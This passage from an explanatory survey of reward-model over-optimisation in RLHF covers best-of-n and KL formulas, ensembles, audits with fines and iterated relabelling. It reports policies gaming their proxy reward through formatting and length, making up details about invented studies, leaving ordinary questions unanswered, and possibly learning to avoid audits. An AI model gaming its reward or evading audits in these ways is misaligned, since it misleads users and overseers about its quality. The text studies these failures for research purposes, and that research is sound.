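| 4 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 1.05 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.69 | 1.00 |

From n = 8 to n = 64 the policy hardly changes, but the formula's value more than doubles, so a plot that used it would show a long flat tail.

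For long responses the error is usually small. Beirami and colleagues show that it cannot exceed 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the reference policy's most likely response. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the formula is accurate to within 0.008 nats at n = 64. The error is more likely to be large for short factual answers and multiple-choice questions. For those cases the researchers propose an estimate based on ε, the selected response's probability under the reference policy. This estimate stays close to the standard formula when nε is small and approaches log(1/ε) when nε is large.

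The direction of the KL divergence also matters. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound of n − 1 − log n for the divergence of the reference policy from the best-of-n policy. At n = 64, this bound is 58.8 nats, compared with 3.17 nats in the usual direction.

Reaching a large divergence from the reference policy with best-of-n takes a lot of compute, since each further nat requires nearly three times as many samples. Coste and colleagues stopped at 12,500 samples per prompt, or about 8.4 nats. Generating and scoring those samples for 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on an A100 GPU. Wang and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, by contrast, ended between 112 and 261 nats.

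### Drawing the best-of-n curve from one set of samples

One set of N responses is enough to estimate best-of-n at every n up to N, which takes much less compute than drawing fresh responses for each n. The estimator, which OpenAI researchers used for the web-browsing model WebGPT, averages over all the ways of choosing n responses from the N, using a shortcut that avoids listing them.

Sort the responses from lowest to highest proxy reward. The response at rank i wins a group of n only if the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 responses below it. Its weight is therefore

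C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimate of true quality is the weighted sum of the gold rewards.

With N = 4 and n = 2, there are six possible pairs. In order of increasing proxy reward, the four responses win zero, one, two and three pairs, so their weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. If their gold rewards, in the same order, are 0.2, 1.0, 1.4 and 0.6, the estimate is (1.0 + 2 × 1.4 + 3 × 0.6)/6 = 0.93. The same four responses give 0.80 for n = 1, 0.80 for n = 3 and 0.60 for n = 4, so the estimated gold reward rises and then falls as n increases.

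The estimator is unbiased and has far less random error than fresh draws using the same compute. It is least reliable when n is close to N. At n = N it puts all the weight on a single response, so researchers average over many prompts and often draw more responses than the largest n they intend to plot.

### Why equal KL is not equal pressure

A policy can move far from its reference policy in KL divergence without getting better or worse at anything. Suppose the reference policy begins 1% of its responses with "Certainly", and a tuned policy begins all of them that way but otherwise writes the same text. The KL divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats. The best-of-n formula gives almost the same value for best-of-256, 4.5 nats, but best-of-256 selects heavily for proxy reward.

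Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable effect. Changes unrelated to reward add divergence without moving either the proxy or the gold reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour greatly. They conclude that KL divergence is suitable for comparing the amount of optimisation within one method, but not between methods. The two methods looked more alike when they plotted gold reward against proxy reward.

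Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculate how much reward a given amount of drift could buy at best. For the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, the gain in mean reward is

β × [KL(π ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π)].

On the bread prompt with accurate scores and β = 1, the two divergences are 0.232 and 0.243 nats, and their sum matches the rise in mean reward from 0.900 to 1.375. The researchers also rewrite the gain as a covariance under the reference policy, which lets them estimate the best possible curve from untuned responses before any training. In tests on safety and summarisation, best-of-n came close to that curve. PPO, DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares responses within a group, fell well short of it at the same KL divergence.

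If over-optimisation begins at 5 nats of divergence under best-of-n and 50 nats under PPO, much of PPO's extra divergence may have produced no improvement, so the gap does not show that PPO is ten times safer.

### Warning signs during tuning

The gap between proxy and gold reward usually opens well before gold reward falls. Wang and colleagues put both rewards on a common scale and call the difference rent, after the economist's term for income that nothing of value backs. Their capture index is

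1 − (gain in gold reward / gain in proxy reward).

It is 0 if the whole proxy gain is real, 1 if none of it is, and above 1 if true quality has fallen.

In one of the researchers' runs, the index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600. Gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed level, so nearly all the later proxy gain came without any gain in gold reward. The index was still far below 1 because it averages over the whole run. Across the four pairings of policy and proxy, it ended between 0.41 and 0.66, with little or no decline in gold reward. The researchers attribute the plateau in gold reward to the KL penalty. A large gap between proxy and gold reward is therefore evidence of wasted optimisation, but the gold curve is needed to find where over-optimisation begins.

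The index can also differ between methods at the same KL, which is the trouble with comparing methods by KL. At a KL of 4 nats, a Qwen policy tuned against a Llama proxy had an index of −0.14 under reinforcement learning and 0.28 under best-of-n. The negative value means gold reward had risen more than proxy reward.

To find out which features the proxy rewarded, Wang and colleagues removed one feature at a time from the policy's responses and scored them again. Formatting accounted for 35% of the added rent when both policy and proxy came from the Qwen family, but at most 4% with a Llama proxy. They also asked the policies about 300 invented studies, laws, novels and other things. Policies tuned against the Qwen proxy made up details in 97% to 100% of cases. Those tuned against the Llama proxy made up details much less often, but left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered.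 The two proxies had almost equal accuracy on held-out comparisons.

Held-out accuracy is a poor warning sign because it is measured on the reference policy's responses, and tuning moves the policy away from them. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) instead measured how often the proxy and the gold model ranked the policy's current responses the same way. As a policy learned to summarise Reddit posts, this agreement fell towards 50%, which is chance level, while the proxy reward kept rising.

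The training method raises the probability of responses that score above their group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. When the proxy puts a response on the wrong side of that average, the update moves the response's probability in the wrong direction. The share of such errors grew during training. For some responses, a small change in the reward model could reverse which side of the average they fall on. Giving these responses less weight kept the accuracy near 60% and avoided the collapse in gold reward.

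Some loss of accuracy may be harmless, since a tuned policy's responses can be closer in quality and so harder to rank. Measuring accuracy also requires new gold labels for each checkpoint tested. In direct alignment, the implicit reward's accuracy is an unreliable guide to quality.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

Disagreement between reward models can be measured without gold labels, by training several models on the same comparisons and finding responses that they score differently. The training data probably does not determine how those responses should be scored.

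In 2023, Coste and colleagues used ensembles of five reward models to detect errors and penalise them. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose five models give one response scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all give another response 2.5. The first response scores higher on the mean (3 to 2.5), but the second scores higher on the minimum (2.5 to 2) and on the mean minus 0.5 times the variance (2.5 to 1).

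Under best-of-n, the two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation, while maximising the models' mean score still led to it when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Under PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it. With a single reward model, preventing it required a KL penalty of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably. Disagreement between the models was also a useful sign of over-optimisation. With noisy labels, the variance between models grew about 2.5 times when the policy maximised their mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty.

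Later that year, Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion using comparisons made by humans instead of a gold model. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed and trained five reward models from each. All 25 reward models had almost the same held-out accuracy, but when two from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, they gave their top score to different responses more than half the time. Their disagreement grew during reinforcement learning. Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles from a single run, which was the kind Coste and colleagues had used.

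Even the more varied ensembles failed when every member made the same error. Policies tuned for helpfulness wrote about half their responses as lists, although only about 8% of the responses in the training comparisons had that format. Summaries doubled in length when policies were tuned for general quality, and omitted numbers when they were tuned for factual accuracy. The ensemble's scores did not reveal these problems because every member scored the responses highly. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that tuning pushes responses so far from the training data that every reward model extrapolates in the same wrong direction.

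Monteiro Paes and colleagues have proved that if the proxies' errors are unbiased and independent, tuning against the proxies' average approaches the result of tuning against the gold reward as the number of proxies grows. They also proved that errors the proxies share do not average out.

Recent experiments have given less favourable results for ensembles used as a penalty. Ono and colleagues tested the variance penalty with three smaller reward models in place of one large one. Training with the penalty did worse than the same training without it in all four summarisation settings, with a win rate of 6% against 21% in the smallest setting, but did better in both settings with general instructions. Wang and colleagues rewarded the lower of two scores from proxies of different families, and the win rate according to the judges fell from 0.666 to 0.614 as responses grew to 728 tokens. An ensemble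 of two is very small, but these two proxies came from separately developed models, which vary more than models that differ only in random seed.

### Auditing responses during training

Wang and colleagues (October 2026) also tried adding a little gold reward to training. Each response is audited with probability p. Unaudited responses receive their proxy reward, while audited ones receive their gold reward minus F times any rent above a tolerance. They set the tolerance at the 90th percentile of rent before reinforcement learning.

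They kept the audit probability p times the fine multiplier F equal to 1, so that frequent small fines and rare large ones had the same expected fine. For example, with a tolerance of 0.5, a response with a proxy reward of 3 and a gold reward of 1 has a rent of 2, of which 1.5 is punishable. If the response is audited, its final reward is 1 − 7.5 = −6.5 when p = 0.2 and F = 5, and 1 − 75 = −74 when p = 0.02 and F = 50. The expected fine is 1.5 in both cases.

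The test used a Qwen policy of 1.7 billion parameters and a Qwen proxy, and ran for 600 steps with two or three random seeds per condition. Gold reward was no longer a neutral measure because it was now part of the training signal, so the main outcome was how often the Gemma judges preferred the trained policy to the policy before reinforcement learning.

| Condition | Responses audited | Judges' win rate | Capture index |
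|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 0% | 0.666 | 0.41 |
| p = 0.02, F = 50 | 2% | 0.672 | 0.20 |
| p = 0.05, F = 20 | 5% | 0.709 | 0.21 |
| p = 0.2, F = 5 | 20% | 0.714 | 0.11 |
| p = 0.05, no fine | 5% | 0.680 | 0.37 |
| Targeted, F = 20 | 8.2% | 0.731 | 0.05 |
| Gold reward only | 100% | 0.757 | −0.26 |

Frequent small fines worked better than rare large ones. The win rate rose by 0.039 for each tenfold increase in p, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.065. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to rare, huge fines letting a few responses dominate a training update. More frequent audits also supply more gold reward. But auditing 5% of responses without fines raised the win rate by only 0.014, compared with 0.043 with fines, so most of the benefit at that rate seems to come from the fines.

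In the second row of the table, rare, severe audits halved the capture index, but the judges saw almost no improvement. Anyone relying on the capture index alone would have counted those runs as a success.

The targeted audits checked responses that the Qwen proxy scored much higher than a Llama proxy did. The researchers set the threshold to select 5% of responses, but the two proxies disagreed more as the policy changed, and the share selected rose to 8.2%. Per audit, targeting was no more effective than choosing at random. Responses just below the threshold were 3.7% more common than a smooth curve would predict, which might mean that the policy was learning to avoid audits. The difference from random auditing was 3.6 points (interval −0.2 to 7.6), so it could be chance.

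### Forecasting the curve from human ratings

Choi and colleagues try to predict the early part of the curve before any optimisation takes place. They start with responses that have a proxy score r and several human ratings, whose average is J. For a small KL divergence d, they show that the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective raises mean human quality by approximately

A√d + Bd.

The first coefficient, A = √2 Cov(J, r)/σ_r, where σ_r is the standard deviation of the proxy score, measures how closely quality follows the proxy. The second describes how the curve bends:

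B = E[(J − E[J]) Z²] − (2/3) E[(J − E[J]) Z] E[Z³],

where Z is the proxy score minus its mean, divided by σ_r. If A is positive and B negative, the gains are starting to flatten.

They tested the forecast on human ratings of summaries, translations and stories, and on summaries with GPT-4o's scores as the proxy. In each case they estimated A and B from 30% of the items and predicted the gain on the other 70%, repeating the split 50 times. At 0.10 nats, the average error was 4% to 17% of the average gain, compared with 5% to 24% using A alone. More flexible statistical methods did about as well as the two-term formula. The main drawback is the need for repeated ratings, since a second opinion on 300 items takes 300 more judgements.

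Most of these tests reweighted existing responses instead of training a model. When the researchers trained one with DPO, using a second reward model in place of human judgements of quality, the trained model achieved about half the gain that the exact solution would have given at the same KL divergence.

The forecast also covers only a short part of the curve. Choi and colleagues checked it up to 0.10 nats, and best-of-2 is usually beyond that. They caution that a negative B does not predict a decline, as the flawed bread proxy shows. Its values of A = 0.64 and B = −0.35 predict a gain of 0.168 at 0.10 nats, close to the true 0.161. Extended further, the same formula would put the peak at 0.85 nats, but the decline actually begins at 0.28, and no amount of optimisation against that proxy can take the policy beyond 0.69.

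## The rise and fall of true reward under best-of-n and reinforcement learning

Ratings collected in advance can forecast only the early part of the curve. To see the rest, researchers have to optimise past the peak and keep measuring, as Gao and colleagues did with their gold model in 2022. Their policies were GPT-3 models fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations, and they used InstructGPT's prompts. They excluded two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters because these did little better than chance. They optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each remaining proxy, using best-of-n and PPO without a KL penalty, and scaled the gold reward to a variance of 1.

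### Two fitted curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. (The forecast from human ratings used d for the divergence itself.) For small changes to a policy, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like a distance. With gold reward R measured from the initial policy's average, Gao and colleagues settled on these formulas:

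best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between methods and proxies, and this β is not the coefficient of the drift penalty in the tuning objective. Roughly, α determines how fast gold reward rises, and β determines how strongly the proxy's errors on unfamiliar responses reduce it.

Each formula has one peak. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at d* = α/(2β). Gold reward therefore peaks at α²/(4β) and starts to fall once the KL divergence passes α²/(4β²). (One caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum reward, but it is the value of d at the maximum.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, which reaches zero at d* = exp(α/β − 1). At that point α − β log d* equals β, so the peak gold reward is β exp(α/β − 1).

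Suppose, for illustration, that α = 1 and β = 0.2 under best-of-n, and α = 0.7 and β = 0.25 under reinforcement learning.

| KL divergence (nats) | Samples needed for best-of-n | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 147 | 1.20 | 1.05 |
| 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 | 1.18 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 1.20 | 1.28 |
| 25 | 200 billion | 0.00 | 1.49 |
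| 36.6 | out of reach | – | 1.51 |
| 100 | out of reach | – | 1.24 |
| 270 | out of reach | – | 0.00 |

True reward peaks at a KL divergence of 6.25 nats under best-of-n and 36.6 nats under reinforcement learning. Whatever the constants, the best-of-n formula returns to zero at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and the reinforcement learning formula at e² times, or about 7.4. Few developers would see best-of-n fall that far because it would take an impractical number of samples, a limit that doesn't apply to reinforcement learning.

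Both curves are fairly flat near the top. Stopping at half the KL divergence at which over-optimisation begins loses 9% of the peak gain under best-of-n and 5% under reinforcement learning, while continuing to twice that divergence loses 17% and 8%. If the formulas are right, a developer who is unsure where over-optimisation begins should risk stopping too early rather than too late.

The best evidence for the best-of-n formula is that it predicted new data, since a formula with two adjustable constants can fit many rise-and-fall curves after the fact. Gao and colleagues chose its form using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats). They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), and the formula predicted the new gold rewards well. They tested the reinforcement learning formula less strictly, by fitting it to the early part of existing runs and extrapolating to the rest.

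The slope of the reinforcement learning formula becomes infinite as d approaches zero, so the formula probably fails when d is very small. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixed this but made extrapolation substantially worse. A power law, d(α − βd^γ), needs a third constant, and γ was small in the best fits, so the curve was close to the logarithmic one anyway. The proxy reward was harder to model than the gold reward. Under best-of-n it looked linear in d, but a straight line fitted it poorly.

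### Why the average has one peak

The curves are averages over many prompts, and a single prompt can behave quite differently. Gao and colleagues give the example of a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. With a proxy of 12 million parameters, the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado, and the proxy reward rose from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold reward fell to −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold reward of 0.55, so on this prompt the gold reward rose, fell and rose again.

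In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) use a theorem to argue that expected true reward under best-of-n has at most one turning point as n grows. The reward can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Their method for choosing n relies on there being a single turning point to find.

The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose we rank the reference policy's responses by proxy reward, and the bottom half have a true reward of 0, the next 30% have 1, the next 19% have 0 and the top 1% have 1. Mean true reward is then 0.31 for a single draw, rises to 0.42 for the best of 3, falls to 0.18 for the best of 15 and rises again to 0.63 for the best of 100, so the curve turns twice.

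The conclusion does hold if quality changes direction at most once as proxy reward increases. The earlier example of response length meets this condition, since quality rises up to 400 words and then falls. Best-of-n weights a response at position u in the proxy's ordering by nuⁿ⁻¹, and averaging with these weights can remove turning points but never add one. It is therefore reasonable to expect a single peak when one main fault lowers quality among the responses the proxy scores highest. But a developer who sees gold reward dip at one value of n cannot be certain that it will keep falling.

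### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave higher peaks in true reward and weaker declines afterwards. Gao and colleagues held the policy and the data fixed and found that both best-of-n constants changed smoothly with the proxy's size, roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count. For reinforcement learning, they could use the same α for every proxy size and lower only β as the proxies grew.

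In the reinforcement learning formula, the onset is very sensitive to β. In the illustrative case above, reducing β from 0.25 to 0.20 moves the onset from 36.6 to 148 nats and raises the peak from 1.51 to 2.44. The same 20% reduction under best-of-n moves the onset only from 6.25 to 9.8 nats and raises the peak by a quarter. Forecasting the onset in a reinforcement learning run from a fitted β is therefore risky, because a small error in β produces a large error in the predicted KL divergence.

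More data also helped, though the constants followed no clear trend. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Above that, every size improved with more data, and larger proxies generally improved faster. Larger proxies did not need much less data to cross this threshold. This contradicted other results inside OpenAI, and the researchers suspect that their set-up may be responsible.

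Training on 2,000 comparisons for four passes instead of one left gold reward unchanged, whereas one pass over 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. The loss on held-out comparisons was 0.686 after one pass over the 2,000, 0.684 after four passes, and 0.655 after one pass over the 8,000. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693.

Gao and colleagues asked whether two proxies with the same held-out loss would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and training data. They found weak evidence that they would. This cannot be a general rule, because the Qwen and Llama proxies described earlier had almost equal held-out accuracy, yet the policies optimised against them developed quite different faults.

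The pattern is clearer when the proxies differ widely in accuracy. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) tuned a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy against three proxies that agreed with the gold model on 73.6%, 85.7% and 95.2% of held-out pairs. Over-optimisation was most visible with the least accurate proxy. The training methods they compared gave similar gold rewards with the most accurate one, because it had little error left to exploit.

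Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation when Gao and colleagues trained policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less, but the two peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. This is surprising because a stronger model might be expected to find the proxy's faults sooner. The researchers suggest that a larger policy may start with a better model of the human demonstrations, while tuning reweights its responses much as it would a smaller policy's. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both models are far weaker than those of 2026.

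Reinforcement learning also reached a higher gold reward than best-of-n, although it needed a larger rise in proxy reward for the same early gain. Its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, because each step changes the policy produced by the previous step. Best-of-n always selects from the initial policy's outputs.

### The KL penalty as early stopping

The usual defence against over-optimisation is a stronger KL penalty. Gao and colleagues tuned a policy with several penalties and plotted gold reward against KL divergence, and all the runs followed the same curve. A stronger penalty made a run settle at a lower KL divergence but did not raise the curve. A penalised run that settles at 20 nats therefore has about the same gold reward as an unpenalised run stopped at 20 nats.

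The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence, as expected of a method that limits drift. But the gold reward did not rise with it, so the gap between the two was larger. The researchers therefore dropped the penalty from their other experiments, but warned that this result might depend heavily on training settings.

PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version. This limit indirectly slows the growth of KL divergence, and it seemed to lead to less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, though Gao and colleagues do not know why.

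Lambert writes that a higher KL penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL divergence, although training may take more steps. Gao and colleagues' runs show no such benefit. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* found that, with one reward model, a penalty strong enough to prevent a decline also lowered performance considerably, which is consistent with the penalty acting like early stopping.

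A KL limit is imprecise because distance from the reference policy does not reliably indicate where the proxy can be trusted. A policy can stay close to the reference and still produce responses unlike any in the proxy's training data, or move far away and produce responses that the data covers well. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) therefore discourages responses that the training data does not support, regardless of their distance from the reference policy. In its experiments, gold reward under KL penalties of various strengths rose only near the initial policy, while the new method avoided a decline at larger divergences.

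A later decline in true reward does not guarantee a better policy. Wang, Liu and Blanchet compared that method with others, using no KL penalty and averaging results over five random seeds. Their own method adds a reward for high-scoring responses that the policy seldom writes, in case the best response is among them.

| Method | Peak gold reward | KL divergence at the peak (nats) |
|---|---|---|
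| PPO | 1.20 | 27.2 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 38.8 |
| Support-based restraint | 0.96 | 42.2 |
| Reward model with an information bottleneck | 0.87 | 44.7 |
| Hedged reward | 1.43 | 32.5 |

The two methods with the latest peaks had the lowest rewards of the five, and the method with the highest reward peaked earlier than GRPO. The researchers chose their own method's settings by a grid search, so its lead may be overstated. The table shows that a later peak can also be lower, so evidence that a training method delays the decline should include both when the reward peaks and how high it gets.

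Practice has moved away from a fixed penalty. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues note that the penalty slows training and that recent work omits it where simple rules check the answers. They warn that omitting it is riskier with learned reward models and judge models.

Their alternative assumes that an exploited fault is often a sharp spike in the proxy reward. If true quality changes smoothly between similar responses, a spike must be an error. They therefore penalise the size of the policy's gradient, which steers training towards flatter regions. In their experiments, this worked better than a KL penalty on preference tuning and mathematics problems. They also found that it helps to reset the reference policy during training, so that the penalty no longer ties the policy to its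 starting point. Their proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, which text does not have. The method also offers no protection where the proxy is wrong over a broad, flat region.

### Collecting fresh labels in rounds

A developer can update the proxy instead of restraining the policy. After some tuning, labellers compare the current policy's responses, the developer trains a new reward model on those comparisons, and tuning resumes. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to estimate the benefit of k such rounds. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances d can be added across rounds.

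If the policy travels a total distance d in k equal rounds, each round covers d/k and gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). Multiplying by k gives

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Fresh labels therefore add βd log k to the gold reward. In the illustrative case, four rounds of relabelling over the distance to the original peak would raise gold reward from 1.51 to 3.61. The added term depends on β but not α, so relabelling offsets the growing harm from unfamiliar responses but not the part of the shortfall that α represents.

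Taken literally, the formula overstates the benefit of adding rounds. Its peak moves to k times the original distance, or k² times the KL divergence, and its height is also multiplied by k. Even at a fixed distance, the predicted gain grows without limit as k increases. This happens because the curve has infinite slope at the origin, and ever shorter rounds use only the part of the curve near there, where the formula is least reliable. Gao and colleagues say that the result can hold only up to some number of rounds, and they leave finding that number to later work.

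Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled responses to 1,000 prompts. The proxies had 70 million or 160 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million. They ran most settings with eight random seeds. Gold reward improved from round to round and the gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds. Some over-optimisation remained after the fourth round in every variant.

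Results depended heavily on where each round started. Restarting from the reference policy and training the proxy on all the comparisons so far worked best. In the first round, gold reward fell below its starting level beyond a divergence of about 200 nats, but after four rounds of restarting it stayed positive even at high divergence. When each round continued from the last tuned policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its mean gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Blending the last policy's parameters with its earlier ones allowed gradual improvement, but the worst runs did not recover.

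These results support relabelling but not the reasoning behind the formula. Gao and colleagues' calculation assumes that each round continues from where the previous one ended, but the variant that did this failed. In the best variant, the policy returns to the start each round, so the distances do not accumulate. The policy improves because the proxy improves, so the formula's constants do not stay fixed either.

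Part of the improvement came from more data, since the pooled set had grown fourfold by the last round. But proxies trained only on the latest 1,000 prompts also did much better than the first-round proxy. Comparisons between responses that the policy has recently learned to write evidently improve a proxy more than the same number of comparisons between the reference policy's responses.

### How much a set of comparisons can support

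Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but could not say by how much. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed an answer. Let M be the number of comparisons and D the KL budget, the largest divergence from the reference policy that a developer allows. (They write K for the budget, which here means the number of responses in a ranked list.) The achievable gain in gold reward grows as

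√min(log M, D).

With a small budget, the gain grows as the square root of the budget, which matches the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves. Once the budget exceeds roughly log M, the comparisons limit the gain and provide no reliable signal for further optimisation.

The theory treats tuning as a simple selection problem. There is a large pool of possible responses, and each has an independent gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For any given prompt, each response is a suitable answer with probability p. The developer sees the results of M comparisons, made without advance knowledge of the rewards or the prompt, and then picks a suitable response. The reference policy picks without using the rewards, so it averages μ. Aouad and colleagues prove that the gain over μ, written Δ, satisfies

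Δ ≤ σ √(2 min{D, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof has two independent parts, one for each limit.

The budget limit uses a standard inequality, which follows from the fact that a KL divergence is never negative. For any two distributions P and Q and any function f, the average of f under P is at most KL(P ‖ Q) + log E_Q[exp(f)]. Let P describe the tuned policy's choices and Q the reference policy's, and let f be t times the chosen response's reward above μ, for some t > 0. The reference policy chooses without regard to reward, so for a normal distribution the last term is at most t²σ²/2. The inequality becomes tΔ ≤ D + t²σ²/2, or

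Δ ≤ D/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2D)/σ, which gives Δ ≤ σ√(2D).

The data limit comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the developer knows nothing about the others, whose expected reward remains μ. So the gain cannot exceed the expected value of Z, the largest reward above μ among the compared responses that suit the prompt, or zero if none is above μ. On average at most 2pM compared responses are suitable. The exponential of a maximum is no larger than the sum of the exponentials, so

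exp(t E[Z]) ≤ E[exp(tZ)] ≤ (1 + 2pM) exp(t²σ²/2).

Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[Z] ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2. Choosing t to minimise the right-hand side, as before, gives E[Z] ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Label errors do not affect the argument, because a noisy comparison still provides no information about responses that nobody compared.

To show that a policy can come close to the bound, Aouad and colleagues choose about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which gives their full ranking. The policy then draws as many suitable responses from this set as the budget allows and picks the highest-ranked one. When both limits are large, its gain is within a factor of √2 of the upper bound.

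The second part of the proof counts distinct responses, and the number of pairs matters only because M pairs contain at most 2M responses. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs but adds only nine responses to the count, not 72. So in this model, breaking a ranked list into more pairs does not raise the ceiling, although knowing the whole order helps the policy approach it.

The ceiling grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. With σ = 1 and p = 0.01, it is 2.26 for 600 comparisons and 4.17 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data does not quite double it.

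### Testing the comparison law

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and Qwen proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The reference policy, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a public collection of user conversations. Pairing the responses gave up to 300,000 comparisons. The team trained ten proxies of each size on data sets of 600 comparisons or more, always with 300 comparisons per prompt, so larger data sets also covered more prompts.

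For each proxy, they found the highest mean gold reward that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. They fitted a straight line to these peaks against √log M, and tried log M, √M and M as alternatives. They repeated the test with exponential tilting, which reweights the same responses according to the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective.

For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward and log M explained 99.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The figures were only 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M, which clearly rules out growth that fast. For the two larger proxies, √log M fitted significantly better than log M under both methods, though by small margins. With the largest proxy and tilting, for example, √log M explained 97.0% and log M explained 96.3%.

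Aouad and colleagues also trained the two smaller proxies on noisy labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of the comparisons. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, log M then fitted slightly better than √log M (95.4% against 95.1% under best-of-n). For the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy, √log M fitted slightly better. They suggest that noise delays the predicted pattern until there are enough comparisons for the errors to average out.

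The range of data also makes the two forms hard to separate. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, log M only rises from 6.4 to 12.6. Curves in log M and √log M that agree at both ends of that range differ in between by at most about 4% of the total rise. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for some kind of slow, logarithmic growth, but much weaker evidence for the square root, which rests mainly on the theory.

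The theory is an idealisation. Gold rewards were not normally distributed on the four prompts the researchers examined. More importantly, the theory gives the developer no way to learn about one response from another. Taken literally, it would predict no gain on the test prompts, since none of the responses to them had been compared. Real reward models do generalise, and Aouad and colleagues use p loosely to represent how much data from some prompts helps with others. The good fit suggests that reward models behave as if they were selecting from a pool of this kind, but the bound is not guaranteed to hold for them.

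### What the comparison law implies for onset

Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget that grows with log(pM). A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Since p can't be measured directly in a real model, the rule is more useful for adjusting a budget than for setting one. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the recommended budget by about 0.7 nats. Under best-of-n, KL divergence is roughly log n − 1, so the useful number of samples grows in proportion to the number of comparisons.

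The law alone does not predict a decline. In the construction that comes close to the bound, the proxy is each response's expected gold reward given the comparisons. Optimising this proxy harder can never lower expected gold reward, which levels off once the comparisons provide no further information. A decline requires a proxy that wrongly gives some responses extreme scores, as real proxies do. Log M indicates roughly where the data stop supporting further gains, while the β term in Gao and colleagues' formulas describes how much gold reward further optimisation loses. The fits do not establish where the decline begins either, because they concern the height of the peak and not the n at which it occurred.

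The budget also cannot carry over unchanged to reinforcement learning. Wang, Liu and Blanchet built the main proxy in their experiments by fine-tuning an existing reward model on about 20,000 gold-labelled comparisons. Even with p = 1, log(1 + 2pM) is only 10.6 nats for that many comparisons, yet gold reward kept rising until 27 nats under PPO and 39 under GRPO. The original reward model's training data cannot explain the difference, because a limit of 27 nats would require hundreds of billions of comparisons. These results are compatible with the theorem because it limits the gain, not the divergence. Much of the divergence in reinforcement learning comes from changes that do not improve reward, so a developer who stopped PPO at log M nats would probably stop far too soon.

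Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies, because best-of-n and tilting only select or reweight responses that the reference policy has already generated. All their labels came from a gold model, with or without added noise. They propose testing the law next with policy training and human preferences.

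## Over-optimisation without a reward model

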